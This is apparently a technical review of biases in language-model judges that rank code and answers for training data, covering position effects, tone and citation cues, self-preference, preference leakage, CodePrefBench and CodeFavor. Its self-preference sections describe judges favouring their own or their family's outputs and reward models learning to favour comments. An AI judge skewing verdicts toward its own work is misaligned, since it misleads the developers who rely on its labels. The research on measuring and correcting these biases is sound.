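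Answers can end up in a fixed order without researchers noticing. CALM's data always put the better answer first, which would have made a judge biased towards the first position look accurate, so Lukassen and colleagues had to shuffle the answers. Gondara and colleagues ran tournaments that compared each pair of answers once, always in the order of the original list. With four answers, Nemotron picked the first in the list as the winner 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the last 44.6% of the time. Without a position effect, each position would have won about 25% of the time.

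Students trained to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Flash's tournament winners did about as well as students trained on answers selected by its ratings, within the accuracy of the experiment. This is only weak evidence that position bias is harmless. The bias behaved like noise here because an answer's place in the list had almost nothing to do with its quality. If the same author's answer had always come first, the bias would have tilted every student's training data towards or away from that author.

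### Averaging, discarding and scoring singly

Averaging a judge's results over both orders removes its overall bias towards one position, but it requires running each comparison twice and doesn't improve accuracy much. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged the typed decision models' probabilities this way, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only Tev1's gain was clearly more than chance variation.

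Averaging also distorts the scores slightly. In the example above, it shrinks the gap in log-odds between the two programs by 16%, but for a pair the teacher would decide 90 to 10, it shrinks the gap by only 12%. Because the shrinkage varies, no single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the averaged labels exactly, so Cai, Fan and colleagues prefer to estimate the order term and remove it. A distortion this small is still a much smaller problem than always showing the programs in a fixed order.

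In the example, discarding contradictory pairs cancels the position term exactly, because the bias favors each program once in every remaining pair of verdicts. Discarding them also doubles the log-odds between the programs, which raises 60% to 69%. This matters little, because every gap grows by the same factor and the ranking stays the same.

The larger drawback is that it discards every pair whose verdict changes with the order. The eight typed decision models gave the same verdict in both orders on 75% to 92% of pairs, but with Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the summaries, a developer would have lost about four-fifths of the data. The losses also fall mainly on close pairs. In the example, 44% of the 60-to-40 pairs survive, compared with 77% of the 90-to-10 pairs. The reward model therefore trains on few of the fine distinctions it will later have to make between a good student's programs.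 A label that survives can still be wrong, since a judge choosing at random would give the same verdict in both orders half the time.

Scoring each program alone avoids order effects. In Gondara and colleagues' experiment, ratings from 0 to 100 agreed with GPT-4's choice of the best answer 54% to 62% of the time, while the tournaments agreed with it 38% to 54% of the time. Random picks would have agreed 36% of the time. The comparison is unfair because the tournaments showed each pair in only one order, when they could have used both.

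Ties are the main drawback of single ratings. On a scale of 1 to 5, the top rating was tied for 60% to 66% of prompts. On a scale of 0 to 100, it was still tied for 40% to 47%, because the judges mostly used multiples of five. One judge did so for 99.6% of its ratings. Two answers got the same rating about as often as they would on a scale with only 7 to 10 evenly used values.

Single ratings can also produce a different ranking from pairwise comparisons. Feng and colleagues compared each judge's separate ratings with its own pairwise verdicts. GPT-5-Chat's matched most often, but they agreed on only 78% of the easy comparisons and 42% of the hard ones. Some mismatches may be ties in the ratings, but a developer who switches format can still expect many labels to change for reasons unrelated to position.

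Other measures help less. Having a judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair cut contradictions in SAGE by 16.1%. Panels of three models contradicted themselves 2% to 13% less often than their best member, while debate between copies of one model usually increased contradictions. Panels may add so little partly because model judges tend to be inconsistent on the same prompts. Across Lukassen and colleagues' tests, a 2026 language model changed its verdict 27% of the time when a typed decision model also changed its verdict, compared with 10% when the decision model did not.

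For most developers, averaging over both orders is the sensible default, because it keeps the close pairs and lets them measure the bias. If they can afford only one call per pair, randomizing the order gives most of the same benefit.

### Tone, citations, padding and names

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help with cues that are attached to an answer. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed, beyond those expected by chance, for the other main cues Lukassen and colleagues tested.

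| Change to the prompt | Five language models of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone in one answer | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Padding in the better answer | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
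| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |

Position, popularity and famous names have little effect on the newest language models' judgments, but tone and citations do affect them. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical 2026 language model's accuracy from 97% to 30%.

That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Both answers in the tone test reached the correct result, and the "worse" one was only less clear and coherent. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to add emotion, and an explanation of a sum may well become less clear when rewritten in a panicked tone. If so, the judge was right to change its verdict. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether tone could make a judge prefer a program that fails to one that works.

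The citations raise a similar doubt. Some are absurd, such as a quotation from Nelson Mandela about a bird leaving its nest, and a judge could reasonably mark an answer down for including it. The typical 2026 language model's accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 31% when it was on the better one, because the model penalised whichever answer had the citation. If the test had put citations only on worse answers, this habit would have looked like good judgment.

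The effect of padding an answer has reversed since the early experiments. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated padded answers higher, as AlpacaFarm's annotators did with long ones, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the worse answer was padded. The 2026 language models rate padded answers lower, and their accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded. The lower ratings may be partly justified, since the padding added only redundant sentences. Still, a developer who adjusts a current teacher's labels to offset a preference for long answers could be adjusting them in the wrong direction.

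Converting a language model into a cheaper judge can also add a bias. When told that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain. Clef and Perplexity Decider, both made from that model, changed 27 and 26 more. The simplest protection is to delete vote counts, popularity claims and model names before the judge sees the programs.

Counting changed verdicts misses part of the effect if a developer trains a reward model on probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did. For tone, order, popularity claims and citations on the worse answer, the typical typed decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. The reward model would learn from those shifts too.

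### Applying the tests to code

None of these five studies aimed to test judges of code, but Lukassen and colleagues' material includes some code. One of their sources pairs tested Python answers with answers from open models. The typed decision models changed their verdicts less on these pairs than on any other source in the same set. After adjusting for the judge's confidence, the odds of a change were 0.40 times those for pairs of GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo answers. This is mildly encouraging, but it covers one dataset and only the cheaper kind of judge, and none of the cues altered the code itself. A judge that resists cues may also still judge code poorly. Lukassen and colleagues cite a comparison in which Jev, one of the typed decision models, came within three points of GPT-6 wherever the text alone settled the verdict, but fell behind on mathematics and code.

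These tests can be cleaner with code. The emotional rewrites might have changed the quality of the answers as well as their tone. With a program, a developer can rename the variables, add an irrelevant comment or claim in the documentation that an expert reviewed it, then rerun the program's tests to check that it still behaves the same way. If the judge's verdict on correctness changes more often than when it judges the unchanged program again, the cue caused the extra changes. The developer can also insert a bug that makes a test fail, which the judge ought to notice. Each cue should appear on the working program in some pairs and on the failing one in others, and the judge should see every pair in both orders.

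## Tests for self-preference

Showing a judge each pair of programs in both orders cancels its preference for a position, but a teacher that compares its own program with another model's may still favour its own. Self-preference is the part of that favouritism that the program's quality doesn't justify. It is hard to measure because a strong teacher often did write the better program, so counting how often it picks its own mixes skill with bias.

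### Separating bias from skill

Tests can separate self-preference from accurate judgment, because they show which program works. In an invented example, a teacher and a rival model each write a program for 5,000 requests, and exactly one program passes the tests on each request. The teacher's program passes on 4,000 of them, or 80%. When the teacher judges the pairs, it picks its own program 90% of the time where that program works and 30% of the time where it fails. Overall, it picks its own program 78% of the time, slightly less often than that program passes, but it still ranks 300 of its own failing programs above working ones.

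Even those 300 verdicts aren't all self-preference. A teacher that couldn't solve a problem may also struggle to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote it. To allow for this, a developer can take the 1,000 requests on which the teacher failed, keep the rival's working program, and replace the teacher's program with a failing one from some other model. Suppose the teacher now picks the failing program 24% of the time. Then

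self-preference = 30% − 24% = 6 percentage points.

Four-fifths of the teacher's wrong verdicts would have occurred even without self-preference. The margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 4 points with 1,000 failures but 17 points with 50, so self-preference is hardest to test for in the best teachers, because they seldom fail.

The replacement also has to be about as bad as the original. Suppose the teacher answered the earlier request for the second-largest number with program C, which fails only on lists with duplicates. If the replacement is program D, which returns the largest number, any competent judge will reject D more readily than C, and the difference will look like self-preference.

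### Self-recognition

Research on the cause of self-preference largely starts from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own news summaries with summaries by people and by each other. They had no independent score for each summary, but they could compare the judges' verdicts. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs of their summaries on quality alone, the percentages of pairs in which each chooses its own should sum to 100%. They summed to more, so either at least one model favoured summaries because they were its own, or each model's preferences happened to suit its own writing.

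Panickssery and colleagues then asked each model which summary it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Training on 500 articles raised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a version recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same pattern. On one of the two news datasets, swapping the labels that named each summary's source reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but on the other it had no clear effect. The researchers took this as evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, but noted that a correlation can't prove it.

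### Tasks with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested self-preference on tasks with known answers: mathematics, multiple-choice questions and MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with strict tests. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

On code, the models that solved more problems were also better judges, with a correlation of 0.90. When exactly one program worked and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, it was right 85% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models' preference for their own output is mostly justified. However, Qwen's accuracy in these cases depended heavily on the opponent. It was 98% against Llama-3.2-1B but 40% against GPT-4o. A teacher that prefers its own programs to those of an equally strong model is therefore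 much less likely to be right.

When a judge's own program failed and the rival's passed, judges that gave a verdict without writing anything first still picked their own 40% to 68% of the time. Writing a short explanation before the verdict lowered this rate for all five judges tested this way. It fell from 65% to 21% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 44% to 35% for Llama-3.3-70B. The rate was between 5% and 16% for reasoning models built on similar bases, but they judged their own programs, so the failures were not the same.

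None of these percentages were calculated with the control from the worked example, so they include every wrong verdict in the judge's own favour, even those the judge would have given to any failing program.

### How much survives the control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added that control to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and Chen. For each question on which the judge had given the worse answer, they found other models' answers that had also lost to the same rival answer. They had the judge compare each of these with the rival, and computed

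excess = average of [s(own answer) − s(other model's bad answer)],

where s is the probability that the judge prefers that answer to the rival's. If several other models had failed on a question, they averaged over them.

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. About half of the results stayed statistically significant, and 44% showed no self-preference or the reverse. The table gives results for six of the eleven judges on MBPP+.

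| Judge | Probability given to its own failing program | Excess over other models' failing programs | Failures tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0% | 6.6 points | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 | 45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 1.0 | 107 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7% | 9.0 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 41.0% | 8.4 | 65 |

The excess on code averaged 4.4 points across all eleven judges and was significant for seven of them. The three largest models all kept a clear excess.

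The 89.6% is a share of all the judge's mistakes on these questions, many of which may be unrelated to authorship. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own failing programs a 25.8% chance of being better, which implies about 15.5% for other models' failing programs, so its own authorship raised the error by about two-thirds. That added error always favors the judge's own programs, so it can do more harm in a training set than the larger part of the error, which has no consistent direction.

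On the news summaries, the control reversed the original finding. When GPT-5 judged which summary was better, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less support than they gave other models' inferior summaries. This reversal depends on GPT-5's judgments and on small samples (59 to 173 summaries), so it doesn't establish that the models are biased against their own summaries, but it removes much of the support for the 2024 result.

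The control has a weakness because two answers can both lose without being equally bad, as programs C and D illustrate. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, once using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge and once using only models of similar overall accuracy. The results agreed with the main analysis but were less precise.

They also retested written reasoning and found that its effect on the excess was inconsistent. Some Qwen judges favoured themselves more when they used it. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' figures, because reasoning can make a judge better at spotting any failing program without making it fairer to other authors. Reasoning is still worth using for a developer who wants correct labels.

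### Judges that favour others

Many requests have no single right answer, so tests can't supply the comparison. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 models' answers to 100 general tasks, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders. The measure is

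self-preference = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer both times − share where it picks a given outside answer both times.

LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and a given outside answer in 43.4%, a difference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% and a given outside answer in 42.2%, a difference of 22.9 points in the other direction. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured others' answers, and three showed no significant preference. A teacher that favours others' answers also produces systematic label errors, because it ranks its own programs too low.

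Yang and colleagues' baseline corrects for position effects but, contrary to their claim, does not remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. It counts every pair of outside answers twice, with each answer taking a turn as the given one, so it always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever the judge's tastes are. A judge that likes and writes long answers would therefore still appear to favour itself. Whether a judge favours its own answers or just long ones may not matter much to a developer collecting labels, since the teacher's programs rank too high either way. It does matter for choosing a remedy, because hiding who wrote a program won't change a taste for length.

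Only three of the 100 tasks involved code, so a developer can't assume that a model's figure here applies to programs.

### Labels that name the author

A judge may also learn from the prompt who wrote an answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of this information from that of a model recognising its own prose. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200, and the same ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Since the ingredients were prewritten, no model could recognise its own writing.

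Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. The advantage disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same rating.

The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and the true author made no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with their ratings of unlabelled selections, six judges rated "own" work higher and "other" work lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings of "own" work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings of "other" work.

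The effect also appeared on research proposals, where the "own" label added about 0.2 points to the overall rating on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the rating for feasibility. Chae and colleagues didn't test code, but a developer can easily create an "own" label by accident, for instance by asking a teacher to judge a program in the same conversation where the teacher wrote it.

Deleting labels is therefore worthwhile, but it leaves any clues to authorship in the text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the writers' identities would not have helped. Unlike the story selections, these answers were full text containing each model's style and opinions.

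### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour answers from a student that has learned to write like the judge. Li and colleagues, whose experiment with students of GPT-4o and Gemini was described earlier, call this preference leakage. The leakage score was 23.6% when the model that wrote a student's training answers also judged the student. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when the judge came from an older series of the same family.

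The effect can pass through an intermediate model. When the training answers came from a model that had learned from the judge's answers, the score was still about 20%. The score rose steadily with the share of the judge's answers in the training data, with no safe threshold. It was higher for programming and writing questions than for mathematics questions.

Self-recognition can't easily explain this preference. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as chance. Yet a small trained classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students had learned distinctive styles and formats, and a judge can respond to these without being able to identify their source.

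Self-preference matters when a developer uses the same teacher to write example programs and to rank the student's programs. The student learns to imitate the teacher's examples, then writes several programs for each new request, some more like the teacher's than others. If the teacher favours the familiar style when ranking them, the reward model learns to treat that style as a sign of quality. Shen and colleagues openly built such a preference into PanGu-Coder2 with a rule that ties go to the teacher, whereas here it would come from the teacher's own rankings.

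Even a slight preference can have a large effect. In an invented example, two styles of program are equally good, and the teacher prefers its own 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a score gap of 0.20. With β at 0.1, the exact RLHF solution given earlier then multiplies the odds of the teacher's style over the other by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A student that began by using both styles equally often would end up using the teacher's 88% of the time. Actual training may produce a much smaller shift.

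Li and colleagues measured a leakage score of 23.6% when students imitated a teacher's answers and 5.2% when the teacher only supplied preference labels for DPO. But in the DPO experiment, the students had first imitated answers written by people, and the pairs came from an existing dataset. Neither figure covers a teacher that ranks programs written by a student already trained to write like it.

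### Rewording the answers

If a judge can recognise its own answers by their style, a developer can change the style before judging. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. On questions about long reading passages, judges then recognised their own answers less often and were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. The same changes had much less effect when judges compared two other models' answers, so the synonyms weren't simply making the answers worse.

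They also tried this on MBPP+ programs written by two Llama models. For example, they rewrote step-by-step code in a more declarative form and reran the tests to confirm that it still behaved the same way. The judges again recognised their own programs less often and chose the working program more often.

When Mahbub and Feng went further and had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, the judge became more likely to prefer its own wrong answer. They suggest that once style no longer separates the two, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. The same could happen with code. A teacher that counts the second 5 in the list 5, 5, 3 as second-largest, and wrote program C accordingly, will prefer C to the correct program B however the two are reworded, though a test can correct the mistake.

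The results for preference leakage are mixed. When Li and colleagues had another model neutralise the style of the answers, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. They also compared several remedies on pairs of answers that people had labelled, in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. The table shows how much more often the judge wrongly chose the student's answer than wrongly rejected it.

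| Remedy | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points |
| Extra instructions | 18.3 |
| Written reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrased answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Calibration on separate labelled pairs | 7.3 |

Only calibration on labelled pairs made a large difference. It estimates the judge's bias on pairs with known answers and corrects the judge's other verdicts for that bias. For correctness, a developer can label the pairs by running tests instead of paying people.

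Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by having four judges pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority of each judge's five picks. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but most of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three judges' bias fell by less than 20% on average.

### Other families and panels

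A judge from another model family avoids self-preference, provided that it is unrelated to every model whose answers it compares. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit with four open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers from all four on 194 general prompts, but never judged their own answers.

Awuni and colleagues measured family bias by comparing different judges' support for the same family's answers. Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 points more support than outside judges did. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, but this measure again mixes bias with quality, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four families'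 and Yi's were the worst.

Judges also assigned about twice the probability, on average, to each token in text from their own model family as to tokens in other models' text. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, which suggests that familiarity explains much of it. Familiarity would also explain how a judge can favour a student it can't identify.

These judges were not very reliable, reversing their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which probably hid some of the family bias. But in the medical test, judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as answers from the same model. A developer who replaces a teacher with a smaller model from the same family may therefore gain little.

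A panel dilutes family bias when its members come from different families. Across the families Awuni and colleagues studied, this bias averaged 6.7 points of support. If one of four judges favors a program by a model from its own family by that much, the panel's mean support rises by only about 1.7 points. If the model that wrote the other program also has a family member on the panel, the two biases roughly cancel. Changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across the four families.

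A panel of model judges can't remove a bias that all its members share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of how verbose an answer was correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Adding more such judges would make the ratings steadier but wouldn't bring them closer to people's.

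Having the student write both programs in each pair, as Dutta and colleagues did, avoids most direct self-preference in code rankings. To limit leakage as well, the teacher that ranks the programs should come from a different model family than the teacher whose programs the student imitated. If one model has to fill both roles, the developer can first run the failing-program test on it and use the tested pairs to calibrate its verdicts.

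## CodePrefBench: developers and models judged against measured code properties

The tests for self-preference checked model judges against programs known to pass or fail. Human annotators are rarely checked this way, so when a teacher model and a person disagree about a program, it's usually unclear which is wrong. But in CodePrefBench, a 2024 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, developers and models chose between the same pairs of programs, and for most pairs their choices could be checked against measurements of the code.

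### How the team built the pairs

The benchmark has 1,364 pairs of Python programs. The 660 correctness pairs come from the short tasks of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and each contains a human-written reference solution and a model's program that failed a test. In the 352 efficiency pairs, both programs work, and the better one is whichever executes fewer processor instructions on a demanding input.

The 207 security pairs began as programs in which a static analyser had found a weakness. GPT-4o repaired each one, and the team reran the analyser to confirm the repair. GPT-4o also wrote new instructions, because the original ones described the insecure version. One of them asked for a SHA-1 hash, an outdated way of fingerprinting data. Given that instruction, DeepSeek V2.5 preferred the insecure program to the repaired one, which used the safer SHA-256.

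The last 145 pairs have no measured label. Their reference is the choice of three developers whose preferences did not conflict.

Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the programs in every category and removed comments from the measured pairs. They also told each judge which property to look for.

### Developers led on correctness and trailed on security

Eighteen developers labelled the pairs of code. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority vote set the label. Nearly all eighteen had programmed for more than two years, and 43% rated their Python skills as advanced. The table compares the developers with four of the larger models.

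| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three developers | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68.9% | 78.3% | 99.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 65.8% | 81.2% | 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 79.9% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.2% | 79.5% | 71.3% |

The developers seldom picked the insecure program, but their security score is close to guessing because they called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure, and the benchmark gives half credit for a tie. That works out to about 153 ties, 47 right choices and 7 wrong ones, so they were right 87% of the time when they chose. Gemini 1.5 Pro also has a low score because it called more than half of the pairs a tie.

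A tie gives no preference label, so a developer who hired these annotators to label security pairs for training would have spent about three-quarters of the money on ties.

Giving ties half credit doesn't change who scores higher. On correctness, the developers would still score 75.5% if all their ties counted as wrong, while Llama-3.1-405B would reach only 71.6% if all its ties counted as right. On security, full credit for ties would raise the developers to 96.7%, still below the best models. The gap is much smaller on efficiency, where full credit would give the developers 80.2%, within about a point of Mistral Large 2.

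The models' near-perfect security scores are little evidence that they can find weaknesses an analyser would miss. The analyser flags known risky patterns, such as a call to Python's exec function, which runs whatever text it receives. A model trained on a lot of security advice can spot many of these without following what the program does. The scores do show that models recognise these patterns better than general programmers do, which is useful for labelling.

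### How each side went wrong

When the models misjudged correctness, they had often invented a fault. One task was to extend a string into the shortest possible palindrome, and the two programs differed only in the direction of one search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet said the correct program would miss the longest palindrome at the end of the string, and DeepSeek V2.5 said it would crash. Both claims were false, and both models chose the broken program, while all the developers chose the correct one.

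The developers tended to overlook details instead. On a task that involved counting lower-case letters, all three annotators missed the words "lower-case", which every model noticed. On another, they couldn't tell two programs apart because they hadn't considered an input of zero.

When judging efficiency, models reasoned soundly but sometimes missed the most important factor. For example, DeepSeek V2.5 preferred a hand-written counting loop to Python's built-in count function, which is fast because it runs as compiled code. The program's text doesn't show this speed, so a judge has to know about it already.

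None of the developers reported low confidence in any category. They reported "very high" confidence on 31.8% of correctness labels, 19.2% of security labels and 11.3% of efficiency labels. They were less accurate on security than on efficiency, even though they were very confident more often, so annotators' confidence can't be relied on to find the weak labels.

The work was also slow, taking an annotator an average of 6.8 minutes for a correctness pair and about 9 minutes for a pair on either of the other two properties. Liu and colleagues trained their own judges on roughly 62,000 labels. At the earlier price of about $6 per pair, that many human labels would cost about $380,000, while Llama-3.1-405B could produce the same number for about $3,800.

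### Was the correctness test fair to the models?

The human lead of 16 points may come partly from testing the code. The annotators' notes mention that manual testing can settle correctness, so some of them probably ran the programs, whereas the models could only read them. A teacher that can run code might close that part of the gap.

Authorship also predicts the correct answer, because in every correctness pair a person wrote the working program and a model wrote the failing one. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that every model judge it tested underrated the correctness of human-written code, with a large effect, possibly because such code looks less natural to a model. A judge with this bias would score lower on CodePrefBench for reasons unrelated to how well it understands the code.

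The bias against human code can't have been overwhelming on these pairs, because a judge that only marked down human code would score well below 50%, and the four small models tested scored about 50%. Familiarity may also have raised the models' scores, since many of the reference solutions closely resemble code in a popular public training corpus. The two effects could cancel out, but nobody has measured them on this benchmark. Using pairs in which the same model wrote both the passing and the failing program would remove this uncertainty.

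### What "human preference" means here

To build the preference pairs, the team had DeepSeek V2 write eight programs for each of 309 programming tasks, then kept the two per task whose text differed most. Three developers then picked the program they would use, or skipped the pair if they saw no difference. The team removed every pair without a consistent preference, which left 145 (47%).

That filter says a lot about how much agreement there was to find. When three people each choose between two programs, they either all agree or split two to one. A split still leaves one agreeing pair of annotators out of three, so if all three agree on a share U of the tasks,

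agreement between two annotators = (1 + 2U) / 3.

If no annotator skipped a task, a U of 0.47 means two developers would agree about 65% of the time, close to the rate among AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers on chat answers. A judge that sided with the majority on all 309 tasks would match a randomly chosen annotator only 82% of the time. Both figures are rough, because annotators could skip.

Mistral Large 2 came closest to the developers, matching them on 71.7% of the 145 pairs. With so few pairs, chance could move that figure by about seven points either way. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, matched them on 66.2%, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but scored 51.4% on correctness to Claude's 65.8%. So a judge that could barely tell working code from broken code could predict these developers' preferences about as well as a much stronger judge.

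A developer collecting "human preference" labels therefore has to decide whose preferences to collect and what question to ask. Project maintainers apply yet another standard. LeadDev, a software-engineering publication, describes a study by the AI evaluator METR in which maintainers reviewing patches blind approved only 68% of the human-written ones, although all of those had passed their tests. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses a further standard, comparing model verdicts with the choices developers make during their own work.

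### CodeFavor: training a judge on changes to code

Liu and colleagues also developed CodeFavor, a recipe for training small, cheap models to judge between two programs without new human labels. The training pairs come from changes to code, on the assumption that a change usually improves the program.

Some of the changes are commits from Python projects. Llama-3-70B read 22,469 of them, explained each one and discarded those without a clear benefit. It rewrote the rest as 20,641 pairs of an older and a newer program. Each pair has a request and a quality to judge by, and the newer program is preferred. In one commit, a developer had replaced file-format names typed directly into the code with named constants, which became a pair about maintainability.

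The other preference pairs come from a critic model. Llama-3-8B wrote programs for about 50,000 requests, and Llama-3-70B reviewed them, accepting 17.9% as good enough. For each of the rest, Llama-3-70B named a weakness and wrote a revision, which became the preferred program. This produced 41,595 pairs.

In the critic pairs, the larger model's program always wins, much as the teacher's always won in PanGu-Coder2. The recipe does not run tests to check that a revision works. Its safeguard is the critic's judgement about whether to accept a draft.

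The training helped all four small models, though not evenly across properties. Gemma-2-9B gained the most, with its average over the three measured properties rising from 60.1% to 77.4%. But security accounts for 14.6 of those 17.3 points, because the untrained model rated about 95% of the security pairs as ties, while the trained one picked one of the two. Its correctness score rose only from 52.4% to 57.0%. The best correctness score among the main CodeFavor models was 62.4%, higher than the 55.7% of the critic that made the training data but far below the developers' 84.9%.

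Accuracy also depended on naming the quality to be judged in the prompt. When the team left it out, average accuracy fell by 5 points for one model and 10 for another, with the largest losses on security.

### Comments

CodeFavor's training pairs contain no comments by default, because the team suspected that a model's comments could make faulty code look correct. To test this, they trained and tested two one-token judges with and without comments. Each cell gives correctness, then the average over all three measured properties.

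| Comments in training | Comments in testing | Mistral Nemo (12B) | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 63.0%, 75.7% | 59.5%, 73.5% |
| No | Yes | 59.1%, 74.8% | 53.3%, 70.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 52.1%, 70.4% | 60.5%, 69.1% |
| Yes | No | 55.8%, 69.1% | 63.2%, 67.9% |

Adding comments lowered the average every time, but it did not always make models worse at judging correctness. After training with comments, Mistral-7B judged correctness slightly better but efficiency and security worse.

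The last row shows that both averages fell further when comments were removed at test time. If comments only misled a judge while it could see them, removing them should have restored its accuracy. Training on commented code seems to have taught the judges to rely on comments, so they did worse without them. A reward model can learn to favor comments in this way, just as it can learn to favor length.

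These were small judges from 2024, and stronger ones may make better use of explanations. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) found that judges did better when they saw the full response, including its comments and reasoning, though the 2026 version adds that misleading comments can still sway them. A developer can strip the comments when collecting correctness labels, but doing so for readability labels would remove part of what the judge is supposed to assess.

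### One model as writer and critic

The team also tried having the same model write and criticise the drafts. The table shows how Mistral Nemo performed as a judge after training on each set of critic pairs.

| Writer of drafts | Critic | Drafts accepted | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | 17.9% | 59.8% | 70.5% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | 27.2% | 58.9% | 58.8% | 87.0% |
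| Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B | 21.6% | 60.7% | 70.2% | 89.4% |

Llama-3-70B accepted more of its own drafts than of Llama-3-8B's, and Llama-3-8B accepted more of its own drafts than Llama-3-70B accepted of those same drafts. The judges trained on pairs from a single model had lower averages. Liu and colleagues connect the higher acceptance rate with self-preference, but the experiment can't show that. Llama-3-70B's drafts are better than Llama-3-8B's, so more of them deserve to pass. Llama-3-8B reviewed only its own drafts, and as the weaker critic it would probably miss more faults in anyone's code. A critic as strong as the writer but from another model family would separate these explanations, as replacement answers did in Roytburg and colleagues' tests.

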